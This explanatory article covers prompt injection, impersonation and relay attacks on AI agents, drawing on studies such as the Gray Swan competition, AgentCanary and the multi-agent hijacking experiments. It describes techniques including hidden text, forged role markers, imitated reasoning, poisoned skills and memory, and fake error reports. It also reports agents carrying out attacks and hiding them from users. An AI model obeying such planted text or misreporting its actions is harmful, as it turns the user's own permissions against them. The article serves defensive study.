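# Prompt injection and impersonation between AI agents, and the screening of incoming messages

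## What AI agents read and why text can command them

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and act for a person or organisation over several steps. On its own, the model only produces text that is likely to follow the text it is given. When it writes a tool call, which is a structured request in a fixed format, ordinary software around the model carries out the request, for example by sending an email or queuing a payment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists web browsers, file systems and payment services among the tools that agents use, and adds that agents increasingly coordinate with other agents. Strangers therefore write much of what an agent reads. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them as though they came from someone entitled to give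 them. Attackers often combine this with impersonation, since anyone can sign a message with the name of a trusted supplier or a colleague's agent.

### One sequence of text

Both problems start from the way an agent takes in text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and presents the same loop as the core of every agent. The software first assembles a prompt, the complete text the model will work on. The prompt contains the system instructions, which set out the agent's job and limits, then descriptions of the available tools, then the user's request. The software converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for words and pieces of words, and the model generates further tokens from them. The output is either a final answer or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to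 the prompt and submits the whole lengthened text to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and a single request can set off hundreds of rounds.

Everything stays in the prompt as the agent works, unless the software condenses a long conversation to save room. The model's intermediate reasoning is added too, according to InfoQ's (2026) summary of the same design. When the user writes again, the prompt includes the earlier messages and tool calls along with the new request. Without condensing, an email that the agent opened in its second step is still there, word for word, when the model produces a payment request in its ninth.

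Every item in the initial Codex prompt is labelled with a role, which indicates how much weight the content should have: system first, then developer, user and assistant. Agents also use a tool role for material fetched from outside. The April 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, uses such distinctions to give each instruction a level of authority, and instructions with higher authority override those with lower (OpenAI, 2025). The first version, from 2024, already required models to treat any instructions inside tool outputs, attachments and quoted text as information by default, a rule that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

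These rules describe how a model should behave, and developers train models to follow them, but no separate mechanism inside the model stops a low-ranking sentence from steering the output. OpenAI says the model is "instructed to prioritize" some instructions over others, so the ranking is only as reliable as the model's obedience to it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how reliably role labels determine the way a model represents text. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which of five role labels a passage had been given. The training data wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each label, so the classifier could learn only from the label's effect. The researchers then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave user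 text a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and tool output at most 20 per cent, which showed that the models represented text that sounded like a user's as user text despite the tool label.

Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file while it summarised a web page. They kept the planted command constant and varied the text around it, including what that text claimed about the command's source. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, was 2 per cent when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70 per cent when it registered most strongly.

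These results come from only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may distinguish roles better. Good scores against known attacks don't establish that they do. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, conventional planted commands succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on all but one model. When the team added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent on every model. The team concluded that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to register where text came from. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that newer models better resist injection typed in directly by a user, but it still advises developers to treat all external content as untrusted. The labels also need protection from forgery. *Same Bytes, Different Authority*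 (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard safeguard leaves the channel for tool output unprotected in 33 of 67 distinct configurations among the most-downloaded chat models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have seen text turn into commands before. Many websites keep their records in databases and query them in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a fragment of SQL into a field on a web page. If the site pastes that fragment into its own query, the database runs it. Attackers have read and altered whole databases this way for nearly thirty years. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer fixes the query in advance and passes the visitor's input separately, as a value, so the database engine cannot interpret any of it as an instruction.

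David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the centre in December 2025, that it is dangerous to treat the two problems as alike. He points out that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so a developer has no separate place to put the supplier's email. Developers can mark the email as data, run a detector over it, or train the model to favour instructions that come from elsewhere. David C thinks some of this is worth doing, but in his view each measure adds a distinction to a technology that inherently lacks one. An engineer who thinks prompt injection is similar to SQL injection may apply one of these measures and consider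 the problem solved.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining security risk. He argues from how present models work and does not rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. His argument applies only to the model itself. Ordinary code outside the model can still block every payment to an unknown account, and he would put most of the design effort into safeguards of that sort. He also points to SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites. Better defaults came only after a decade of compromises and leaks.

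### Four attacks that are easy to mix up

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. In February 2023, a Stanford student typed instructions into Microsoft's Bing Chat that overrode the company's own, and the chatbot revealed its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who needs no access to the system plants instructions in content that an agent reads as part of its task, and the agent follows them. David C's example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate adds a line of hidden text telling the model to approve the application, the recruiter sees an ordinary CV, and the candidate gets the interview. The attacker here is an outsider and the victim is the user, whereas the Stanford student was a user working against the developer.

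Jailbreaking instead targets the limits that a model's maker has trained into it, such as a refusal to explain how to synthesise drugs. Ye and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models, none of which complied with more than 4 per cent. Standard jailbreaks also had success rates of at most 4 per cent, according to figures the researchers took from OpenAI's model documentation. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning and justified an answer, models of the GPT-5 series complied with 17 to 52 per cent of the requests, and the other three models with more than 80 per cent. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. This jailbreak is also a direct injection, because the user's text passes for something with more authority than a user has. Other jailbreaks involve no such pretence, and many injections ask only for things the model's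 maker allows, such as approving a CV.

Agent spoofing means posing as another agent, its owner or its organisation to gain trust or entry. A similar attack was used on Bing Chat before agents were common, when another student confirmed the leak of the guidelines by posing as an OpenAI developer. He typed his claim straight into the chat, so this was also a direct injection, but it worked because of the false identity. Spoofing can also succeed without any planted instruction. For example, a forged invoice only has to look genuine.

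### The confused deputy

An attacker who succeeds with an indirect injection can use powers that belong to somebody else. Computer scientists called this the confused deputy problem long before language models existed. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

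A set of University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describes how this goes wrong. The compiler also recorded each customer's computing time in the system's billing file, so it had permission to write to that file, while customers did not. A customer then named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let the output overwrite the bills. The safeguards all worked, but the compiler held authority from both the customer and the system, and it used the system's authority to carry out the customer's request.

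Hardy concluded that computers need capabilities. A capability combines a file's name with the right to use it, so a customer who wants output written to the billing file has to supply the right to write there, which he doesn't have.

An agent is a deputy in the same position, since it holds its owner's permissions while it reads a stranger's text. The problem is harder to fix in an agent, because the model produces a tool call from the whole prompt at once and there is no reliable record of whose text caused it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which an injection does as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He also cites a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The rule comes from an online exchange between Baibhav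 Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022.

### A message about a bank account

Two open standards let more parties send text to an agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another through self-descriptions called agent cards and hand one another tasks. With MCP, even a tool's description is outside text, and Chu warns that a malicious MCP server, which an agent cannot tell from a legitimate one, can hide instructions in that description. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what a tool can access, covers only the agent's built-in command tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

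Suppose a wholesaler runs a purchasing agent that can read messages from suppliers, look up orders and prepare payments. A message arrives, supposedly from a regular supplier's agent, stating that the supplier has changed banks and giving the new account details.

When the agent opens the message, the text is added to the prompt below the wholesaler's instructions. The agent then looks up the supplier's orders and finds an unpaid one, and that record is added too. The model now has an amount from the wholesaler's records and an account number from the message, and the obvious next step is a tool call that combines them. If the message is false, that call would misuse the agent's authority to make payments, much as Hardy's compiler misused its authority to write to the billing file. Willison and Bista's rule would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from preparing any payment while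 it was working on a supplier's message, which is much of what the wholesaler wanted it for.

Before the agent acts, someone therefore has to establish who sent the message and what the text will make the agent do. Ye and colleagues observe that a request to transfer funds is routine from a manager but may be catastrophic from a stranger, even if the wording is identical. Knowing one does not establish the other, since an impostor can send a polite notice of new bank details that contains no instruction for a filter to find, and the supplier's real agent, correctly identified, can pass along hostile text that it picked up from somebody else.

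## How planted instructions take over an agent

An attacker doesn't need a false identity if the agent follows instructions from anyone. Suppose a manager asks an assistant agent to summarize the urgent emails in her inbox. One unread message looks like ordinary marketing but contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent does both and gives her a sensible list of everything else. The manager misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the agent.

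Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used a scenario like this in a public competition to attack AI agents. Greshake and colleagues had already described the attack in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. Dziemian and colleagues credit that paper and a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro with formalising the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

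### From the planted text to the false report

The attacker first places text where the agent will read it. To reach the manager's inbox, the attacker needs only her email address. The instruction can appear openly among ordinary sentences, but attackers often hide it from people. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that on web pages they shrink the text to a single pixel, make it almost transparent, or put it in comments and metadata that a browser does not display. A model that receives the page as text processes tiny or transparent letters like any others.

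The agent then retrieves the text during legitimate work. It opens the marketing email because the manager asked it to go through her inbox, so nothing about the request looks unusual. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an injection may also take effect without any input from the user.

Once the email is in the prompt, both it and the manager's request can influence what the model produces next. The software has labelled the email as tool output, but Ye and colleagues' experiments showed that wording can affect the model more than the label does. Some participants in the competition wrote text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Others forged the markers that separate one speaker from another, so that the email seemed to be followed by a message from the user. The attacker also benefits because the harmful action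 resembles the agent's ordinary work. A mail assistant, for example, routinely marks emails as read. Dziemian and colleagues chose actions of this sort for their scenarios, although each was plainly against the user's interests.

If the model follows the planted instructions, the agent becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. The model writes a tool call, and the surrounding software executes it with the manager's permissions. The mail server has no grounds to refuse the request, because it is valid and comes from her account.

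The attacker can also shape the agent's final report to the user. Users tend to see only this final response. Most agents also keep a record of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complicated for people to check in practice. In one of their shopping scenarios, the user asked the agent to post a five-star product review, but the planted text told it to post a one-star review and assure the user that the five-star review was up.

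### Entry points and the access they require

Attackers can reach an agent through almost anything it reads, but some routes demand much more of them than others.

| Entry point | Where the planted text sits | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | A comment, review or advertisement on someone else's site, or an entire page | An account that can post there, or a website of the attacker's own |
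| Email, chat or calendar | The body of a message or the details of an event | The owner's address or contact details |
| Document | Visible or hidden text in a file | A pretext for sending the file, such as a job application |
| Code repository | A comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change | The right to propose changes, which many public projects give to anyone, or a repository that the owner decides to copy |
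| Tool or skill | The tool's description, its instructions or its code | An owner who installs it, or control over one that the owner already uses |
| Stored memory | A saved preference, rule or false fact | An earlier attack that made the agent save it, or direct access to the store |

An attacker can use the first four without breaking into anything. Email is the most open of them, and Gibney tested it for the security company Forcepoint in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. He defined success in advance, hid an instruction in an email's formatting, and ran that email and harmless ones through a summarising program. The hidden instruction worked every time. He had deliberately left the program without safeguards, so his result does not show whether the attack would work on a defended product.

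Tool descriptions give an attacker a better position in the prompt than emails, which affect the agent only once it opens them. Codex, for example, loads tool descriptions before the user's request, so a poisoned description is in the prompt from the start of the task, even if the agent never uses the tool.

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that prepares an agent for a particular kind of job. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests poisoned skills along with other entry points. Agents carry out its 496 tasks with working tools inside isolated containers, so the researchers can check which files changed and what data left the container. For 110 of the tasks, the researchers took malicious skills from public collections. Many of these skills also do the job they advertise.

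Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B model ended with an unsafe outcome in 13.7 per cent of tasks when the harmful part of a skill was visible in the skill's written instructions. The figure rose to 76.5 per cent when the researchers moved the harmful part into the scripts that the skill runs. The twelve models averaged 62 per cent with the scripted version. An agent that runs such a script executes hostile code without necessarily following any planted instruction, and a filter that reads incoming messages would have had nothing to examine.

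In another 104 tasks, Li and colleagues started the agent with a memory that someone had tampered with. A hidden rule in the memory tied a dangerous action to a harmless-sounding phrase, which appeared in the user's ordinary request. The rate of unsafe outcomes ranged from 3.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.3 per cent for GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and averaged 42 per cent. The researchers think that most agents trust their own memory and don't check it as they might a new document.

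These memory tasks don't account for the difficulty of getting the rule into memory, but it can be done. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted lasting spyware instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. For instructions planted in emails, web pages and other outside content, Li and colleagues' average success rate was only 9 per cent. An attacker who can get into an agent's skills or memory has usually had to do more work beforehand, but these figures suggest that the attack is then more likely to succeed.

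### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan AI, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, held the competition on its public website. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI laboratories sponsored it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios. The 464 participants competed for 40,000 dollars in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, roughly 3 per cent of the time.

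In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for work such as shopping, healthcare or finance. In 15 it was a programming agent inside a software repository, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario fixed the user's request, the place where the attacker's text would go and the harmful action the attacker had to cause. The organisers treated four scenarios as a pilot and left them out of the main results.

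In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to succeed. Software checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a separate language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. The attack needed more than 7 on each, and one criterion was always whether the reply concealed the attack. Seven scenarios used only the tool-call check and two used only the reply check, so concealment was required in 34 scenarios.

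The rule makes the published success rates lower than the rates of harm. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5 per cent. It carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its reply passed the second check in only about half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5 per cent. Only 24 per cent of its harmful actions came with a reply that passed, so it did what the attacker wanted about four times as often as its published rate. An alert owner might have caught the other cases from the reply, though that could be too late to stop a payment or the deletion of a file.

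Every model failed at least some of the time. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Overall, attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools (4.82 per cent), followed by computer use (3.13 per cent) and programming (2.51 per cent). Some models departed from this order, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst at computer use, with attackers succeeding 16.2 per cent of the time.

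The organisers suspect that programming agents did better because their scenarios came from transcripts of real programming sessions, which may resemble the data developers use in safety training. But in many of the tool scenarios, a language model made up the tools' replies. If the organisers are right, the gap partly reflects how the scenarios were built.

Greater general ability gave little protection. Dziemian and colleagues compared attackers' success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak relationship that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. The model's family, and presumably the way its developer trained it, mattered more. Anthropic, whose models performed best, had proposed the competition and commented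 on its design, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes it unlikely that attackers went easier on some companies.

#### Reusing an attack that works

The organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to test whether an attack written against one model would work on another. The results depended heavily on which model the attack was first written against. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks the strongest model can therefore expect to break weaker ones with the same text.

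Some texts also worked in different scenarios with very little change. Sixty-three nearly identical submissions, which presented the whole conversation as a simulation with its own controls, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Across all attempts, imitating the model's reasoning was the most successful technique, at 4.3 per cent, and emotional appeals were the least successful, at 1.6 per cent. Most of the other techniques were within a percentage point of the top rate. The organisers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, so imitating it may work better or worse on models that use it. Ye and colleagues found that such imitation did work on models that reason before they answer.

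#### How far the rates carry over

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because participants knew more than real attackers usually would. They could see the conversation so far and were told the exact tool call to aim for, both of which a stranger writing to a company's agent would have to guess.

But the rates are also averages over all attempts, including many failed experiments by people of very different skill. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who already has a working text for one of those models, and uses it in a setting like the original, therefore has a far better chance of success than the published 0.5 or 1 per cent.

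Persistence also helps attackers. The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, an attacker can expect about one success in every 200 new texts, and an agent that accepts messages from anyone may receive that many in an afternoon.

The competition was single-turn, so each participant's text reached the agent once, and the agent then acted without receiving another message from the attacker. A real attacker could also adapt to the agent's replies. For example, someone posing as a supplier could write to the wholesaler's purchasing agent, read the answer and adjust the next message over several days. Dziemian and colleagues left such exchanges to future work.

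The organisers also asked providers to turn off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models, so the results describe the models alone. A filtered service should do better, but this competition cannot show by how much. All 13 models date from 2025, and later versions may resist more attacks. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added for the rerun, was vulnerable to 16 per cent of the collected attacks, compared with 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

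### Planted text with and without its surroundings

An attacker may control only a few lines of what an agent reads, such as a comment on a genuine web page, or may own the whole page. Li and colleagues compared these two situations in the 181 AgentCanary tasks that deal with indirect injection. In one version, the planted instruction sat inside material that the agent needed for its task. In the other, the instruction replaced that material.

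Of the three existing attack templates tested, the one that presented its instruction as important was generally the most effective. The table gives results for that template on six of the twelve models, with averages over all twelve. "Unsafe" is the share of tasks in which the harm largely or wholly occurred. "Noticed" is the share in which the agent clearly recognised the threat.

| Model | Unsafe, with surrounding text | Unsafe, instruction alone | Noticed, with surrounding text | Noticed, instruction alone |
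|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 57.5% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 11.0% | 51.9% |
| GLM-5 | 9.4% | 23.2% | 14.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.9% | 34.8% | 17.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.2% | 43.6% | 39.2% | 46.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 17.5% | 26.5% | 21.7% | 48.0% |

Agents noticed the instruction more often when it stood alone, but they also obeyed it more often. Across twelve models and three templates, the unsafe rate rose in 35 of 36 comparisons and stayed level in the other. Li and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off for the attacker, in which ordinary text around an instruction hides it but also weakens it.

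That explanation is plausible, but removing the useful material also left the agent unable to complete the user's request, with only the planted instruction on the page to act on. Some of the increase may come from agents that had nothing else to do. A test in which the agent could find the useful material elsewhere would help separate the two explanations.

An agent can avoid harm from a planted instruction without noticing the attack, so it may not raise the alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided harm in more than 95 per cent of tasks when other text surrounded the instruction, but clearly recognised the threat in only 11 per cent. Li and colleagues call this "silent obedience", meaning that the agent keeps to its task without realising that anyone has tried to divert it. They consider this safety brittle because a small change in the planted text might make the attack succeed. The owner also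 learns nothing about the attempt and so has no reason to block the sender.

Fixed templates probably make the models look more resistant than they are. GPT-5.4 scored zero, the best possible score, with surrounding text, but its developers could have seen the templates' wording in advance. The competition's participants, by contrast, could revise their text after every failure. Another weakness is that Claude Opus 4.6, which came top, also judged all the results. The team chose it after a small trial in which its judgements agreed best with people's, but a judge from a different developer would have been more reassuring.

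Rankings from any one test deserve some caution. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models through four safety tests and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models in the same order. The tests covered different risks, including direct misuse, so this result does not show that two injection tests would rank models differently. But it does mean an owner cannot assume that a model that resists injection is safe in other respects.

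### Planted instructions on the public web

Attackers have begun to try this outside the laboratory. In April, Google (2026) published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. The search covered static sites such as blogs and forums, but not social media, which Google left for a separate study. It also could not find instructions in private emails or documents.

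The first difficulty was distinguishing attacks from writing about attacks. Early searches produced an overwhelming number of false alarms, many of them from research papers, educational posts and security articles that quoted planted instructions to explain them. Google found both harmless and malicious instructions among the real ones. Some website owners played pranks on visiting agents, such as telling them to change their tone, and others asked agents to remind users to check the facts.

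The malicious instructions were meant to promote websites in search results, keep agents away from content, steal data such as the keys that give access to online services, or delete files. This category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's account does not give the number of pages behind that increase, so the figure shows growth but not how likely an agent is to come across a hostile page.

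Google's researchers judged the attempts crude. According to SecurityWeek, they thought the instructions to delete files were unlikely to work and saw no sign that attackers were yet using published research techniques at scale. They expect attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

In the same week, Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten planted instructions that the company had found on live websites. The attackers' aims included committing financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint's monitoring flagged pages that contained familiar attack phrases, so it would tend to miss instructions that were worded more carefully. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' security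 team Unit 42, also reports injections found on live websites.

Two of the Forcepoint examples were attempts to get money. One contained a complete PayPal transaction with directions for agents that can make payments. The other was meant to steer an agent's payment to a donation link on Stripe, another payment service. Neither could do much harm to an agent that only summarises pages. The writers were targeting the kind of agent that has a payment tool, as the wholesaler's does.

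All of this is evidence of attempts. Help Net Security's account of the Google and Forcepoint findings includes no victim, no payment an agent made and no file an agent deleted. Researchers have shown that injections can work on products in everyday use. Dziemian and colleagues cite Rehberger's demonstrations against Microsoft Copilot and the programming agent Devin, among others. But researchers' demonstrations do not show how often criminals succeed. Losses may also go unrecorded, because the victim of a hidden attack has little to report.

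Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several unrelated domains, which its researchers take as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. One of the ten instructions seemed to be a test that its author had spread widely, possibly to find out which AI systems would respond before trying anything more damaging.

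## How an attack passes from one agent to the next

Companies often divide a job among several agents, each with its own tools. The wholesaler could replace its purchasing agent with a mail agent that reads suppliers' messages, a payment agent that prepares transfers, and an orchestrator that chooses other agents and gives them tasks. This looks safer than giving one agent both powers, because only the mail agent would read text from strangers and only the payment agent would have access to the money.

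Suppose a supplier's message contains a planted instruction to settle an overdue balance through a new account. The mail agent has no payment tool, so it cannot carry it out. But its job is to report what needs doing, so it tells the orchestrator that a balance is overdue and gives the account number. The orchestrator passes this to the payment agent as a short, ordinary request, and the payment agent prepares the transfer without any direct contact from the attacker.

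An attack can pass between agents when one agent reads hostile text and restates it as an ordinary task, and a second agent obeys because the request comes from another agent in the same system. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, compare this to laundering, because the attacker's request ends up looking like the output of a trusted agent. Chu warns that one compromised agent can affect a whole network this way.

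### What the second agent cannot see

The payment agent may see only the task and not the email behind it, so it cannot tell that a stranger supplied the account number. Some systems pass on more, such as those Triedman and colleagues studied, where each agent could see part of what the others had done and reasoned. But a model also has to give that history the right weight, and Ye and colleagues' experiments with role labels showed that wording easily overrides a label.

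The limits of the user's request disappear too. The manager asked for a summary of her inbox and never authorised a transfer, but the payment agent has standing permission to pay suppliers and uses it for whatever the orchestrator assigns. The wholesaler withheld the payment tool from the mail agent to keep strangers' text away from the money, and the relay gets around that precaution without breaking any access rule.

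The handover can also remove the signs of an attack. The original email might have contained invisible text, forged markers or a passage imitating the model's reasoning, any of which a filter could detect. After the mail agent paraphrases it, only a plain sentence about an overdue balance remains. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, points out that every agent in such a chain may be doing what its designers intended. Chu likewise argues, more generally, that the harm comes from a combination of permitted actions, each of which may be harmless alone.

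Paraphrasing can also work against the attacker. A mail agent that condenses a long message to two lines may drop the planted instruction, and it may be lost at any later handover too. An attacker therefore needs a request that survives rewording, or an agent that passes the text on unchanged. A good summary is likely to keep a request to pay a certain account, because it is short and looks important.

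### Hostile peers and text that copies itself

Everyone who owns an agent in the wholesaler's relay is honest, but the wholesaler may also deal with an agent that belongs to the attacker. For example, its purchasing agent might open a session with a supplier's agent to ask for a quotation. The supplier's agent gives a sensible price, answers a question about delivery, and then slips an instruction into its third reply. A check of only the opening message will find nothing wrong, because the session is legitimate and the wholesaler's agent started it.

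Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation for studying such encounters, with agents acting for buyers and sellers. The platform authenticates the agents and routes their messages, but a registered seller's agent can still try to cheat. The researchers test psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection in markets with high and low competition, and judge each tactic by how far it distorts the market's outcomes.

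Of these tactics, only prompt injection is meant to give the buyer's agent new instructions. When a seller exaggerates its quality or invents a certificate, the buyer's agent still follows its original instructions but relies on false information. This may be just as bad for the buyer, but a filter that looks for planted instructions would have nothing to flag.

An attacker can also write text that makes each agent pass on a copy of it. *Prompt Infection*, a 2024 paper by Lee and Tiwari, describes this method, which resembles a computer worm, a program that spreads by sending copies of itself to other machines. Triedman and colleagues define prompt infection as self-replicating malicious instructions that spread between agents. The wholesaler's relay needs no self-copying text because the attack ends once the mail agent hands over one false task. Self-copying text could reach agents that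 its author knows nothing about, but the copying instruction has to survive every handover. A filter can also look for that instruction, because ordinary business messages rarely ask the recipient to reproduce them in full.

Researchers know little about how attacks on groups of agents develop over weeks or months. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by how quickly the attack or defence takes effect. Some papers fitted several categories, which gave 144 classifications. Only nine covered threats that build up across sessions or have no single moment of attack and that concern agent coordination, the wider supply of tools, or governance. Chu did the sorting alone and does not claim that the counts are exact, but the gap is large enough that some errors would not close it.

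### Refusing a user and obeying a colleague

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model treats a dangerous request differently when a fellow agent makes it. They built three small applications and tried to make the model in each install malware on the computer that hosted it. Their prompts combined the malicious program, commands for running it and a message meant to persuade the model to comply. They wrote these prompts to work on any model.

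In one application, the attacker typed the request directly to an agent that could use the computer's command line. In another, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent searched for the answer in a collection of documents that included a poisoned one. The last application had two agents. The first spoke to the user and searched the documents, while the second worked only from what the first passed on. The first agent retrieved the poisoned text and forwarded the commands in it. The researchers then observed whether the second would run them.

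| Who delivers the malicious commands | Models compromised, of 18 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The user, directly | 17 | 94.4% |
| A poisoned document | 15 | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 18 | 100% |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and that developers have trained the models' safeguards mainly for conversations with people. The strongest evidence is that some models refused commands in one setting but ran the same commands when another agent sent them.

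However, the finding about trust depends on at most four such models, one that had resisted the direct request and three that had resisted the document. The other fourteen or fifteen had already failed both tests, so their obedience to another agent adds little evidence. Each application also had its own system prompt, so the sender was not the only thing that changed between the tests. A cleaner experiment would vary only whether the request claimed to come from a user or an agent.

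The percentages are also shares of models rather than of attempts, so 100 per cent means that the researchers compromised every model through a peer agent at least once, even if some attempts failed. All the models date from July 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones against injection. But good results in tests where a user or a document delivers the attack would not show that this weakness is gone, because a model can pass those tests and still obey malicious instructions from a peer agent.

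### False error reports

The second agent in the Calabrian experiment received an openly dangerous command, but Triedman and colleagues showed that an attacker can get a harmful result even when no agent receives an instruction that looks like an attack.

Agents produce both data, such as the contents of a file, and metadata that coordinates their work, such as status reports and error messages. An orchestrator relies on the metadata to decide what to do next. If an agent reports that it could not open a file, the orchestrator looks for another way to open it. This flexibility is a large part of what makes such systems useful.

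In the simplest version of the attack, the user asks to see a file and the orchestrator sends a file-reading agent to fetch it. The file's contents imitate an error report that the file must be run as a program before anyone can read it. The file-reading agent passes this on accurately to the orchestrator, which treats it as an obstacle to the user's request. The orchestrator then assigns the file to another agent that can run code, and that agent executes the attacker's program.

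Triedman and colleagues also define the attack formally, describing a system as a directed graph in which each point is an agent and each connection is a channel between two agents. A run of the system is a trace, the ordered list of the agents' actions, and the output of each action helps determine which agent acts next. A hostile document hijacks the system if, after an agent has processed it, the rest of the trace consists of actions that the attacker chose. The definition doesn't require any agent to break its rules.

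The team tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, changing their default settings as little as possible. A malicious web page caused the systems to run harmful code between 45 and 64 per cent of the time, averaged across models. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack succeeded every time. Indirect injection attacks previously published by other researchers almost never worked on the same systems, so testing with only those attacks would have made the systems look safe.

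The attack also worked in systems without a central orchestrator, where agents take turns in a fixed order. Text, images, audio and video could all carry it. Running the system in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, protects the user's machine but not the passwords, emails and files that the agents need inside the container.

An attack could still succeed after one agent had recognised the danger, because the system kept trying to finish the task. In one AutoGen run, the programming agent refused to write malicious code. The file agent then wrote its own harmful program as an example, with a comment warning readers not to execute it, and the agent that ran code executed it. In a Crew AI run, the orchestrator recognised that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It created a harmless dummy file, read that, realised that it was not what the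 user wanted, and then ran the original.

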